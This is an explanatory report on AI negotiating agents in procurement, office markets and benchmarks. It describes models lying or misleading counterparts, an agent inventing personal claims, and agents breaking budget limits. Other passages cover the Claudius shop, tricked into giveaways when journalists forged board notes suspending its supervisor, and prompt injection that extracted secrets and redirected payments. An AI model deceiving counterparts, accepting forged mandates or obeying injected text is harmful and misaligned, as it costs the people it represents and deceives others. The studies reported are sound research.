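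Those factors are assumptions, and the researchers treat the result as a stress test. Two programs can finish a round in seconds, so a real company may lose almost nothing from a few extra rounds. Delay matters more when each reply waits for a person, as in Walmart's 11-day negotiations, or when the goods are perishable.

The same factors had the largest effect on how the two sides divided the surplus, because a party that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. Buyers took 71% of the surplus when they had the higher factor (0.9 against 0.4) and 40% when the seller did. The theoretical shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models stayed much closer to an even split than rational players would. A company can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions, regardless of how much it actually loses by waiting. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as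 buyers if their instructions made them less patient than that factor implied.

The split of the surplus also depended on the model. Buyers averaged 40% when both sides used the same OpenAI model, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the three companies' best models faced one another, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. A company that picks a model for its general ability could therefore end up with one that negotiates poorly in the role it needs, whether buyer or seller.

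Weak models also signed deals that lost money. All the agents had instructions to refuse such deals, yet one side accepted a loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's. These were the only two models that did not reason step by step before answering. The three strongest models never accepted a loss when negotiating against copies of themselves. The researchers recommend that companies using weaker models have a separate program check the profit before a deal becomes binding.

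### Selling lettuce in 22 seconds

Speed matters most when goods spoil. About a third of perishable food in the United States, worth roughly $166 billion a year, is sold in one-off deals that growers still arrange by phone. Strawberries or lettuce last two to three weeks, and the negotiations routinely take up half of that time. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a system that four students built for iTradeNetwork, which runs a trading platform for fresh food.

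Sellers post what they have and buyers post what they need. A matching program compares price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and opens a negotiation only if a deal looks possible. Each product has its own agent, with fixed limits and a style such as cautious or aggressive, so one company can run many negotiations at once. When two agents agree, the deal is provisional. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, compares it with the likely results of the other open negotiations. Suppose a grower has a provisional deal worth $1,000 and an 80% chance of one worth $1,300 elsewhere. The second is worth $1,040 on average, so the Orchestrator might wait for it, even though the grower could end up with nothing. A person approves, changes or rejects the Orchestrator's choice.

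The Orchestrator approved 56% of the deals that the agents had agreed, and the whole process took 22 seconds. If buyers learn to expect that many agreed deals won't be approved, they may keep looking elsewhere after they agree, and lose some of the time saved.

These results don't include any sales of real produce; the next step is a pilot with real buyers and suppliers. The published agreement rate of more than 90% comes from 182,812 simulations. MIT's international competition between AI negotiators had the same number of negotiations, so the rate may describe the competition's general bargaining exercises rather than food sales.

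### Better deals or pressure on small suppliers?

Walmart's savings could come from trades that help both sides, or from small suppliers making concessions because they are afraid to refuse such a large customer. A supplier gains from cutting its price only if it gets something in return that it values more.

Some suppliers gained earlier payment, better termination terms and chances to sell more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, which also notes that most of Walmart's tail-end suppliers welcomed their first opportunity to negotiate. In follow-up surveys, 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make counter-offers. Bloomberg reported that about three in four preferred the AI to a person, and Pactum reports that 82% did in a later campaign on payment terms. Suppliers can also decline, and about a third of those in the pilot made no deal. By Pactum's count, 37%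 of the suppliers it contacts never start a negotiation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of these suppliers had never negotiated with a human buyer at Walmart and had little basis for comparison. They were also judging an important customer's system, which may have made them reluctant to criticize it. The refusal figures don't show whether the firms that declined lost orders later, and Pactum advertises that its customers can relaunch negotiations "in one click" with suppliers who declined. In year-end campaigns, Pactum's software asks every supplier for a discount, and in the example Pactum gives, the supplier gets nothing in return.

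Payment terms are a better test, because it matters whether payment moves earlier or later. Suppose Walmart buys $100,000 of goods a year from a small firm that borrows at 12%, while Walmart borrows at 5%. Paying 30 days later ties up about $8,200 of the supplier's money, which costs the supplier about $990 a year and saves Walmart about $410, so together they are about $580 worse off. If Walmart instead pays 30 days earlier in return for a 0.7% discount, each side gains nearly $290. Large buyers can usually borrow at lower rates than small suppliers, so early payment for a discount tends to create surplus and late payment tends to destroy it. Walmart's pilot lengthened payment terms on average, and Pactum advertises a median gain of 30 days among suppliers whose terms moved in the buyer's favour. A supplier may receive enough in exchange to compensate, but the delay itself looks more like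 the result of pressure than a joint gain.

Automation alone does not seem to win better prices. In the field experiment in *AI and Procurement*, a trading company asked suppliers on an online platform for quotes through either a simple chatbot or a person. Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence* reports that, across nearly 4,000 quotes, chatbots received an average discount of 18.0%, compared with 19.2% for female buyers and 21.0% for male buyers. That chatbot only requested prices and could not trade one term for another. Still, the result suggests that Walmart's savings come from asking suppliers nobody had asked before, from useful trades, or from its size.

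The published figures can't separate these causes because they measure what the buyer gained. Suppliers' profits before and after the negotiations would show much more. The evidence so far fits a mixture of causes, and which one applies to a given supplier probably depends on its bargaining position. *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an analysis by the investor Activant Capital, predicts that a supplier's ability to resist a buyer's agent will depend on how easily the buyer can replace that supplier.

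In experiments reported in *Brave new procurement deals* (2025), suppliers trusted a buyer's chatbot more when it was instructed to be cooperative than when it was instructed to be competitive. They were also more satisfied with the outcome and keener to deal with it again. Suppliers who faced the competitive chatbot became more insistent and intimidating themselves.

Small suppliers may eventually use their own agents. The head of Genuine Cable Group, an American firm with 1,200 employees, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expects his customers to negotiate with his company by chatbot, while it prepares one for its own suppliers. An agent could calculate what a 30-day payment extension would cost a small firm before the firm agreed to it, but the firm would still have no other customer as large as Walmart.

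## Project Deal and Project Swap: agents that trade for individual people

Walmart has professional buyers who can set its software's limits and check the results, but someone who asks an agent to sell a bicycle has no such staff and usually no record of what similar bicycles sold for. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long test in December 2025 in which agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. The researchers secretly ran some of the agents on a weaker version of the model.

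### A market with no human sign-off

Each participant first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the participant later received a gift card worth $100 plus what the agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat app. A program gave them turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal, all in ordinary language. The agents could not ask the people they represented questions or seek their approval for a deal. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

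Four versions of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, determined which goods people would exchange, and they learned which one it was after answering a survey about the results of all four.

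In that real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Each deal had two sides, so the average participant took part in about five. The participants then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew about their principals, and the agents sometimes filled them badly. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for two employees to share a day with a dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. The agent made this up, as Cicero did when it claimed to be on the phone with its girlfriend, and the principal had no chance to correct it before the other side read it.

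### What the stronger model was worth

In the two mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given an average of about five. Haiku's users might otherwise have made some of those deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the other three, although one of those three was also all-Opus.

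The stronger model, Opus, also got better prices. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. The same item brought $2.68 more when Opus sold it and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. Together they imply that an item would cost about $5 more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if the roles were reversed.

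The clearest example is a broken folding bicycle, which had the same seller and buyer in two of the markets. It sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. The buyer had told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In the $65 market, this agent began by pleading for any bicycle at all and told the whole market that it had up to $100, which probably weakened the buyer's position. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the bicycle's faults and offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint.

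The $27 difference is a transfer between two colleagues, because the same bicycle changed hands either way.

Models were assigned at random in the mixed markets, so the comparison is more reliable than one between people who chose their own agents. It doesn't isolate skill at haggling, because Opus may also have found better trading partners, which is just as useful to the person it represents. When Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $40 and let the buyer bargain it down to $35. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65.

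### Losses that principals did not notice

The survey asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Averages near the middle can hide unfair deals that cancel out. For example, if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, Haiku's losses as a buyer would offset its losses as a seller. Participants also rated their satisfaction with their deals on a seven-point scale, which doesn't have this problem. Satisfaction was only about 0.2 points higher with Opus, well within the margin of error.

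Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had produced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a modest preference for Opus could have gone undetected. People may also have had good reasons to prefer a Haiku bundle, since getting a book you want can matter more than saving two dollars on it.

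The survey showed these participants the results of all four markets, so they were better able to notice a loss than ordinary customers would be. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 in an ordinary market never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

Experience would not help an individual much either. Suppose luck typically moves the price of a deal by about $10 up or down. Over five deals, the average would still vary by about $4.50, so a person could not tell whether their agent was losing $2.50 a deal or had just been unlucky. A company with 10,000 deals could measure its average to within about ten cents, and would soon replace such an agent.

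This weakens the usual protection against a bad product, which is that dissatisfied customers leave. To find out how good an agent is, someone has to give the same mandate to several agents and compare the results, as Anthropic did. Few individuals could run such a comparison themselves, which supports proposals for independent bodies to test and certify agents.

### Hard bargaining and short interviews

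Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." These instructions made little difference to the results. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid $0.56 more than others, also within the margin of error.

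This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may own or want different things. Anthropic also acknowledges a tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform. Agents in the conquest game with secret goals also won more often when told to ask for better terms.

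Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to find them a book they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This time the researchers set the instructions, so differences between participants could not explain the result.

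Project Swap also measured how well the agents predicted their principals' preferences. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of the possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though the agents still got about four in ten pairs wrong.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Better bargaining would not have fixed that or stopped an agent from buying a second snowboard. Someone who receives a disappointing free book loses very little, but the harm is much greater if an agent chooses a cheap flat that is too far from work. The commute could easily go unmentioned in a five-minute conversation with the agent.

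### Costlier mistakes in simulated markets

Zhu and colleagues included much more expensive goods in their simulations. To measure what a weak agent costs its user, they started with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining for both sides, then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. On average, the weak agent cost a seller 9.5% of the price and a buyer roughly 2%.

A price cut takes a larger share of the seller's profit than of the price. If goods cost $80 and normally sell for $100, a 9.5% cut in price reduces the profit from $20 to $10.50. The average payment in this comparison was over $1.4 million, so the weakest buyers' 2% loss came to nearly $30,000. The high average also means that expensive houses dominate these percentages, which may not apply to phones or cars.

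The seller's choice of model affected the price more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by 14.9 points. Project Deal found nearly equal effects for the two roles, so the difference may come from the simulation, in which only the seller knew the wholesale cost. But if it also holds in shops, customers would gain little by upgrading their agents, and the price would depend mostly on the merchant's model.

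Some buying agents also exceeded their budgets, but only when the budget was below the retail price. This included cases where the budget was 20% below the wholesale cost and the only sensible decision was to walk away. An overspending agent is therefore most likely to harm people with the least to spend. Some selling agents sold below cost, and those using the smallest Qwen model did so in almost a fifth of the cases in which the buyer had the lowest budget.

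With a budget 20% above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked what the buyer could afford. The buyer's agent answered, despite its instructions, and the seller raised its price towards that number. The cowboy agent in Project Deal ran on a much stronger model but still volunteered its budget.

Most of the models in these simulations are now old. Recent models break hard limits much less often, but they still differ in the prices they negotiate. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bought stock from simulated suppliers, and each reached a deal in at least 96% of its completed negotiations with honest suppliers. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range on average, while Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The choice of model affected the result about four times as much as the supplier's behaviour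 did. Users of either model would have seen a completed purchase, with nothing to show that one of them had paid too much.

### Talking an agent out of its principal's money

The agents in Project Deal traded only with one another. People who deal with an agent directly can look for arguments that make it give away its principal's money. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ordered the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

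Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also sold many cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking its costs. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

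Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer models ran the shop and could always see what it had paid for its stock. New instructions told them to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

The researchers added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which lost the shop money in other ways. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

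In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test a newsroom shop run by the AI agent Claudius. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 of them joined the chat and twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero. They first persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", and later forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its supervisor, another agent. Both agents accepted the forgery without question, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

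Claudius also bought wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5 that the journalists had presented as a marketing expense. It gave them all away, and within three weeks it had lost more than $1,000. It offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray, according to an account in To Vima by the journalist who hosted the experiment.

Most customers wouldn't spend three weeks trying to break the system, as the journalists did, but a fraudster would, and these tricks required no technical skill. The forged notes worked because the agent let the people it was bargaining with change its mandate. A better bargaining strategy would not fix this, but the shop could have used a till that refused any price below cost, whatever the agent had agreed, and let the agent take new instructions only through a channel that customers could not reach.

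Anthropic suspects that many of these failures happened because the model was trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A model usually works for the person it is chatting with, but in a shop that person is a customer, and generosity towards them costs the business it works for money. Anthropic was still working on this conflict of loyalties in October 2026, when it was consulting law firms about how an agent should represent its client while respecting the other side (Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). Companies have meanwhile given such agents more authority. By August 2026, Claude was managing the staff of a San Francisco store and had fired one of them (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*).

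### From an office to an open market

Project Deal's participants were volunteers from a company that makes AI, so they probably gave better instructions than most people would and were more forgiving of the results. They were also colleagues, and one asked his agent to be friendly because he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. Strangers who will never meet again have less reason to be fair. Nobody in the office market had much reason to plant a prompt injection to gain a few dollars. Participants were also spending money that Anthropic had given them, which may have made them less sensitive to small losses.

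All the agents ran on Claude, which may have made it unusually easy for them to reach agreements. Anthropic sells both models it compared and benefits from a finding that the stronger one gets better deals. The size of the advantage may not carry over to other developers' models, although E-Commerce Bench found large gaps among them too.

A generally more capable model is not always a better bargainer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its negotiation score. In one comparison from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers using the old GPT-4o-mini made an expected profit of $2,782 after counting failed talks and deals that lost money. Buyers using the much newer GPT-5.2 made $2,059 because they left more of the surplus to the seller. However, GPT-4o-mini's buyers may have done well because they mostly faced copies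 of the same weak model.

In Project Deal, people did better with a strong agent than with a weak one. The experiment can't show whether either agent did better than people would have done alone, because no group of participants traded for themselves.

### Narrower or wider gaps

That missing comparison matters a great deal for whether cheap agents would make bargaining power more equal, because many people would otherwise not bargain at all. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for personal agents, covers 18 kinds of negotiation that an individual might delegate. In 13 of them, the individual negotiates with an institution over such matters as a medical bill, an insurance claim, a salary or a rent renewal, and may not know that the terms are negotiable.

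Suppose a landlord asks for $100 more a month, and tenants normally just pay it. A tenant with a weak agent gets the increase down to $80, and a neighbour with a strong agent gets it down to $50. Both save money, but the first tenant's increase is $30 a month larger than the neighbour's, and the first tenant has no way of knowing this. If the landlord learns to expect haggling and starts asking for $130, a third tenant who has no agent is worse off than before. The same technology can therefore reduce inequality between tenants and landlords while increasing it among tenants.

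The landlord can use an agent as well. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who rely on small models running on their phones while large merchants use powerful models in the cloud. A merchant can also test several agents on thousands of customers and keep the one that earns the most, while each customer makes too few deals to do the same.

Cheap agents can still bargain well. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent built on a mid-sized Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained it by trial and error, with rewards based on results that a program could check. Against a seller running on GPT-5.4, which it had never encountered in training, it outperformed buyers on much larger models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and never exceeded its budget. Consumer groups could in principle offer an agent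 like this to everyone, but companies could use the same training method, and they have records of their past negotiations to train on.

Skill also matters less when one side has no alternative. In the MERIT experiments, buyers did worse against a monopoly whichever model they used. An agent is most likely to help where there are many sellers and the buyer has never had time to approach them. A tenant whose agent contacts twenty other landlords may find a better fallback option (BATNA), which strengthens their position even if the agent haggles badly. An agent can't do the same for a patient disputing a bill for a past operation, because it is too late to get a quote from another hospital.

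## The MIT negotiation competition: which tactics win, and how often agents lie

In Project Deal, the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025 varied the instructions and kept the model the same. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts telling an agent how to negotiate, and the organisers ran the agents against one another more than 180,000 times. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) describes the results.

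### The bargaining and the scores

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to act as if it knew nothing about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, in three settings: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

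The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell theirs to the shop for $40, so the surplus was $80. The two contracts each covered several issues.

The researchers measured value claimed as the agent's gain over its fallback option (BATNA) or, in contract negotiations, as its points out of 3,500. An agent whose contract talks failed got 500 points. Value created was the sum of both sides' points. To measure satisfaction, the researchers had the opposing agent fill in a questionnaire designed for people, which asks about fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process. Agents also scored better if they needed fewer messages.

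An AI's answers to such a questionnaire are only a rough guide to what a person would feel. When the researchers had an AI read 228 transcripts and answer as the human negotiator would, its ratings correlated with the negotiators' own at 0.58.

The prompts made a large difference. In the chair negotiations, the worst agent gained $9.80 on average and the best gained $49.13. Most agents were much closer together, with a standard deviation of less than $5, and at least one entrant was not trying to win, since the entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible". Instructions may have mattered less in Project Deal because they came from short interviews and went to much stronger models, which were free to use all they knew about bargaining.

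### What warmth and dominance were worth

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an interest in the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness and pushing for one's own interests, for example by opening with an extreme offer. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

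Warm agents did better overall but worse within the deals they made. The table shows the estimated effect of 50 extra points of warmth on what an agent claimed for itself.

| Negotiation | Average result | Effect of warmth, all talks | Effect of warmth, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | −$1 (could be chance) |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
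| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents scored higher overall because more of their negotiations ended in a deal. Only 63% of rental negotiations reached a deal, which brought an agent about 2,700 points on average, compared with 500 for a failure. Ten more deals per hundred negotiations therefore added an average of about 220 points per negotiation, more than the roughly 90 points a warm agent gave up in each deal. Warmth also raised the total value created in both contracts, because more talks succeeded.

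Dominance had a smaller and less consistent effect. Agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance earned about $4 more per completed chair deal and 28 more points per employment deal, but there was no clear difference for the table or the rental contract. Together, warmth and dominance explained about 1% or less of the variation in earnings across negotiations, so both are weak predictors of any single result.

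These are correlations between prompts and results, and people who write warm prompts may also write prompts that are better in other ways. Entrants did not expect warmth to win. After seeing their first-round results, the 157 who took part in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant.

The advantage of warmth may also be smaller today, because it depended on how often talks failed. GPT-4o-mini's chair negotiations failed 32% of the time, although any price between $40 and $120 would have suited both sides. Newer models seldom miss a possible deal, so warmth has far fewer failures to prevent, while warm agents may still get worse terms in the deals they make. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports another limit, raised by Jared Curhan, one of the researchers. A party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however coldly the other side treats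 it. Many of Walmart's small suppliers are in that position.

### A bully, a therapist and a planner

The most dominant prompt, written for an agent called The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. It instructed the agent to lie about deadlines, invent competing offers, make threats and never show weakness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from this agent, so it claimed little value.

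In one chair sale, the selling agent insulted the buyer's offers and refused to go below $140. The buyer had offered $125, which was $5 more than the shop's price and would have given the agent more than the whole surplus. The agent turned it down, and the buyer went to the shop. The agent also made the more basic mistake of telling the buyer that it could otherwise sell the chair for $40.

Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt described it as a therapist whose main goal was to build rapport by asking questions, naming the other side's feelings and giving compliments. The prompt also told it to open with an extreme offer, keep its own limit secret and use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. This combination worked on every main measure, including the counterpart's satisfaction.

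One of Therapist 2.0's deals shows that a counterpart can be satisfied without having done well. The agent sold a chair for $126 and added a small cushion, and the buyer thanked it warmly, although the shop would have charged $120. As in Project Deal, the losing side gave no sign of noticing. An agent that questions people sympathetically to find their limits could also leave a human buyer pleased with a bad deal, and a human may reveal more than a program would.

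NegoMate, the overall winner, won through preparation. Its prompt made it write notes before bargaining on its role and goals, how much each issue mattered, an acceptable price range, a walk-away point, the other side's likely priorities and a plan for concessions. It had instructions to hide these notes from the counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points in the two contracts, and came second for counterpart satisfaction and third for value created.

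Preparation of this kind helps weak models most. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business-school negotiation courses to test a similar aid, which made agents track the other side's preferences and plan each round. When copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, the aid raised the share of the possible surplus they captured from 75% to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 80% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 96% to 97% for GPT-5. Pairs of business students reached 87%. Many current models already reason before they answer, so a prompt like NegoMate's would probably give them a smaller advantage.

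One entrant used prompt injection to make other agents reveal private information. Its agent ranked second in value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which ruined its overall score. A company that cared only about price would not have this reason to avoid the tactic.

### How often agents lie

PieArena also measured lying. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts, without knowing which models had written them, and identify the lies. They checked its verdicts against those of human annotators and other models. The results varied widely:

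| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 11.3% |
| Grok-3 | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |

Both Grok models had low lie rates and were still competitive negotiators. Lie rates also varied with the type of negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when there were several issues to settle and 50% when there was only a price, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that negotiators with only a price to discuss fall back on claims that nobody can check, such as high costs, an urgent deadline or a quote from elsewhere.

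Such rates depend on where the judge draws the line between a lie and ordinary haggling. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measured how often negotiators in a simulated house sale told one clear-cut lie, inventing an alternative offer. The worst of four small models, also a version of o4-mini, did this 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people in the same exercise. This narrow definition produces much lower rates than PieArena's.

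*Used Car Salesbots?*, the study of honesty introduced earlier, scored agents from 0 to 4 instead of using a count. An agent scored 0 for outright lies, 1 for statements that were misleading but technically true, and 2 for keeping quiet about damaging facts without misleading anyone. It scored 3 for being open but self-interested, and 4 for helping the other side even at its own expense.

Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained against copies of themselves over cheap groceries such as a kilogram of rice. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' reservation values, while the other knew only its own and the range its counterpart's fell in. The first judge's scores for the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled without lying outright. A second judge agreed closely on which groups of agents were less honest but classed more statements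 as outright lies.

### Why a lie may not pay

In the grocery trials, the agent that knew the other side's limit and was willing to mislead consistently got the worse price, although both should have been advantages. The uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, regardless of the model or its role.

The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose a seller needs at least $2.00 for the rice and the buyer would pay up to $2.40. The uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it may open at $1.30. The seller knows that $2.40 is possible but opens at only $2.30. If both made equal concessions, they would meet at $1.80, which the seller can't accept. The seller therefore stops conceding near its limit of $2.00, and the buyer raises its offer to about that price and takes nearly all the surplus.

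Uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both agents knew both limits. Their ignorance worked like committing to a tough position. The informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more than they did when both sides had full information. They sent misleading messages but did not follow them with demanding offers.

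The misleading messages seem to have helped little. When the researchers removed all messages and let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, informed sellers did better, and the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half. Removing the messages made no clear difference for informed buyers. Lying may still have helped, because nobody ran the same trials with informed agents that had to be honest, and those agents might have done worse than the ones that could lie.

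Lies about price may also achieve little for more general reasons. A seller can claim it can't go below $60 whether or not that's true, so a sensible buyer gives the claim little weight and watches the offers instead. If the buyer does believe the lie, it can prevent a deal that would have suited both sides. A lie that succeeds can still damage later business, but both studies used single encounters in which agents had no reputation to lose. Lying ought to be most attractive in such encounters.

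In PieArena, the model that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. The difference between always and never lying corresponded to only 3.2 percentage points, or about $1 in the $30 chair deal from the start of this report. This is a correlation across models, so something else about the models that lie more may explain it.

The grocery researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a buyer or a seller, rewarding it only for its own profit. Training moved the price in its favour by roughly 35–47% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.7 points, although the reward did not depend on honesty. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by agreeing.

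The trained buyer's advantage nearly vanished when the researchers removed the messages, which suggests that it had learned to gain by talking. The trained seller relied on aggressive offers. Without messages, it still got high prices, but in one test its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus. A company that trains an agent on profit alone may therefore get one that misleads people more effectively than an ordinary model, and if a whole industry does so, buyers and sellers may gain less in total.

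### Knowing what the other side wants

The informed agents in the grocery trials knew the other side's limit but failed to use it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents also failed to use knowledge of the other side's priorities. They had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. In some trials, the buyer, the seller or both received a list of what mattered most to the other side.

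Sellers who received such a list did worse, although a good negotiator would use it to make trades, such as a luxury interior for a higher price. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract, their average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. Buyers who received a list gained almost nothing.

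By the middle of the talks, the agents had usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly in their written reasoning. But when they conceded on one of those priorities, they rarely gained anything on their own priorities in return. Sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior without getting a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

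When the agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before every offer, each proposal looked more sensible on its own, but the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20% and the deals were no more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents can describe a trade but can't coordinate a series of trades over several rounds.

Claude Opus 4.7 did use knowledge of its counterpart well in TERMS-Bench, but it bargained only over price, against a program that followed a fixed rule. The car negotiations had ten terms and a counterpart that adapted. They used two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, so stronger models may do better.

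Small models can fail to use a strong bargaining position. In the simulated house sale, where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides, people typically settled in the middle. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the seller's best price, whichever side had a strong alternative. A person who finds a good alternative could gain nothing from it if their agent doesn't use it.

### Markets of agents and the people outside the deal

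An agent's weaknesses can also hurt people who take no part in its negotiation. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses, such as restaurants, whose agents reply with proposals. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

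If real buying agents behave like this, a restaurant that offers a better meal at a lower price would lose the order to one with a faster computer. Businesses would have a reason to spend money on speed instead of quality. Customers would get worse offers without seeing the ones their agents had ignored. A buyer can reduce the problem fairly easily by having the agent wait until a deadline and compare all the proposals in random order.

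The researchers also let some businesses use false credentials, psychological pressure and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but prompt injection led GPT-4o and some small open models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Honest competitors lose those sales because of deception in a conversation they never saw.

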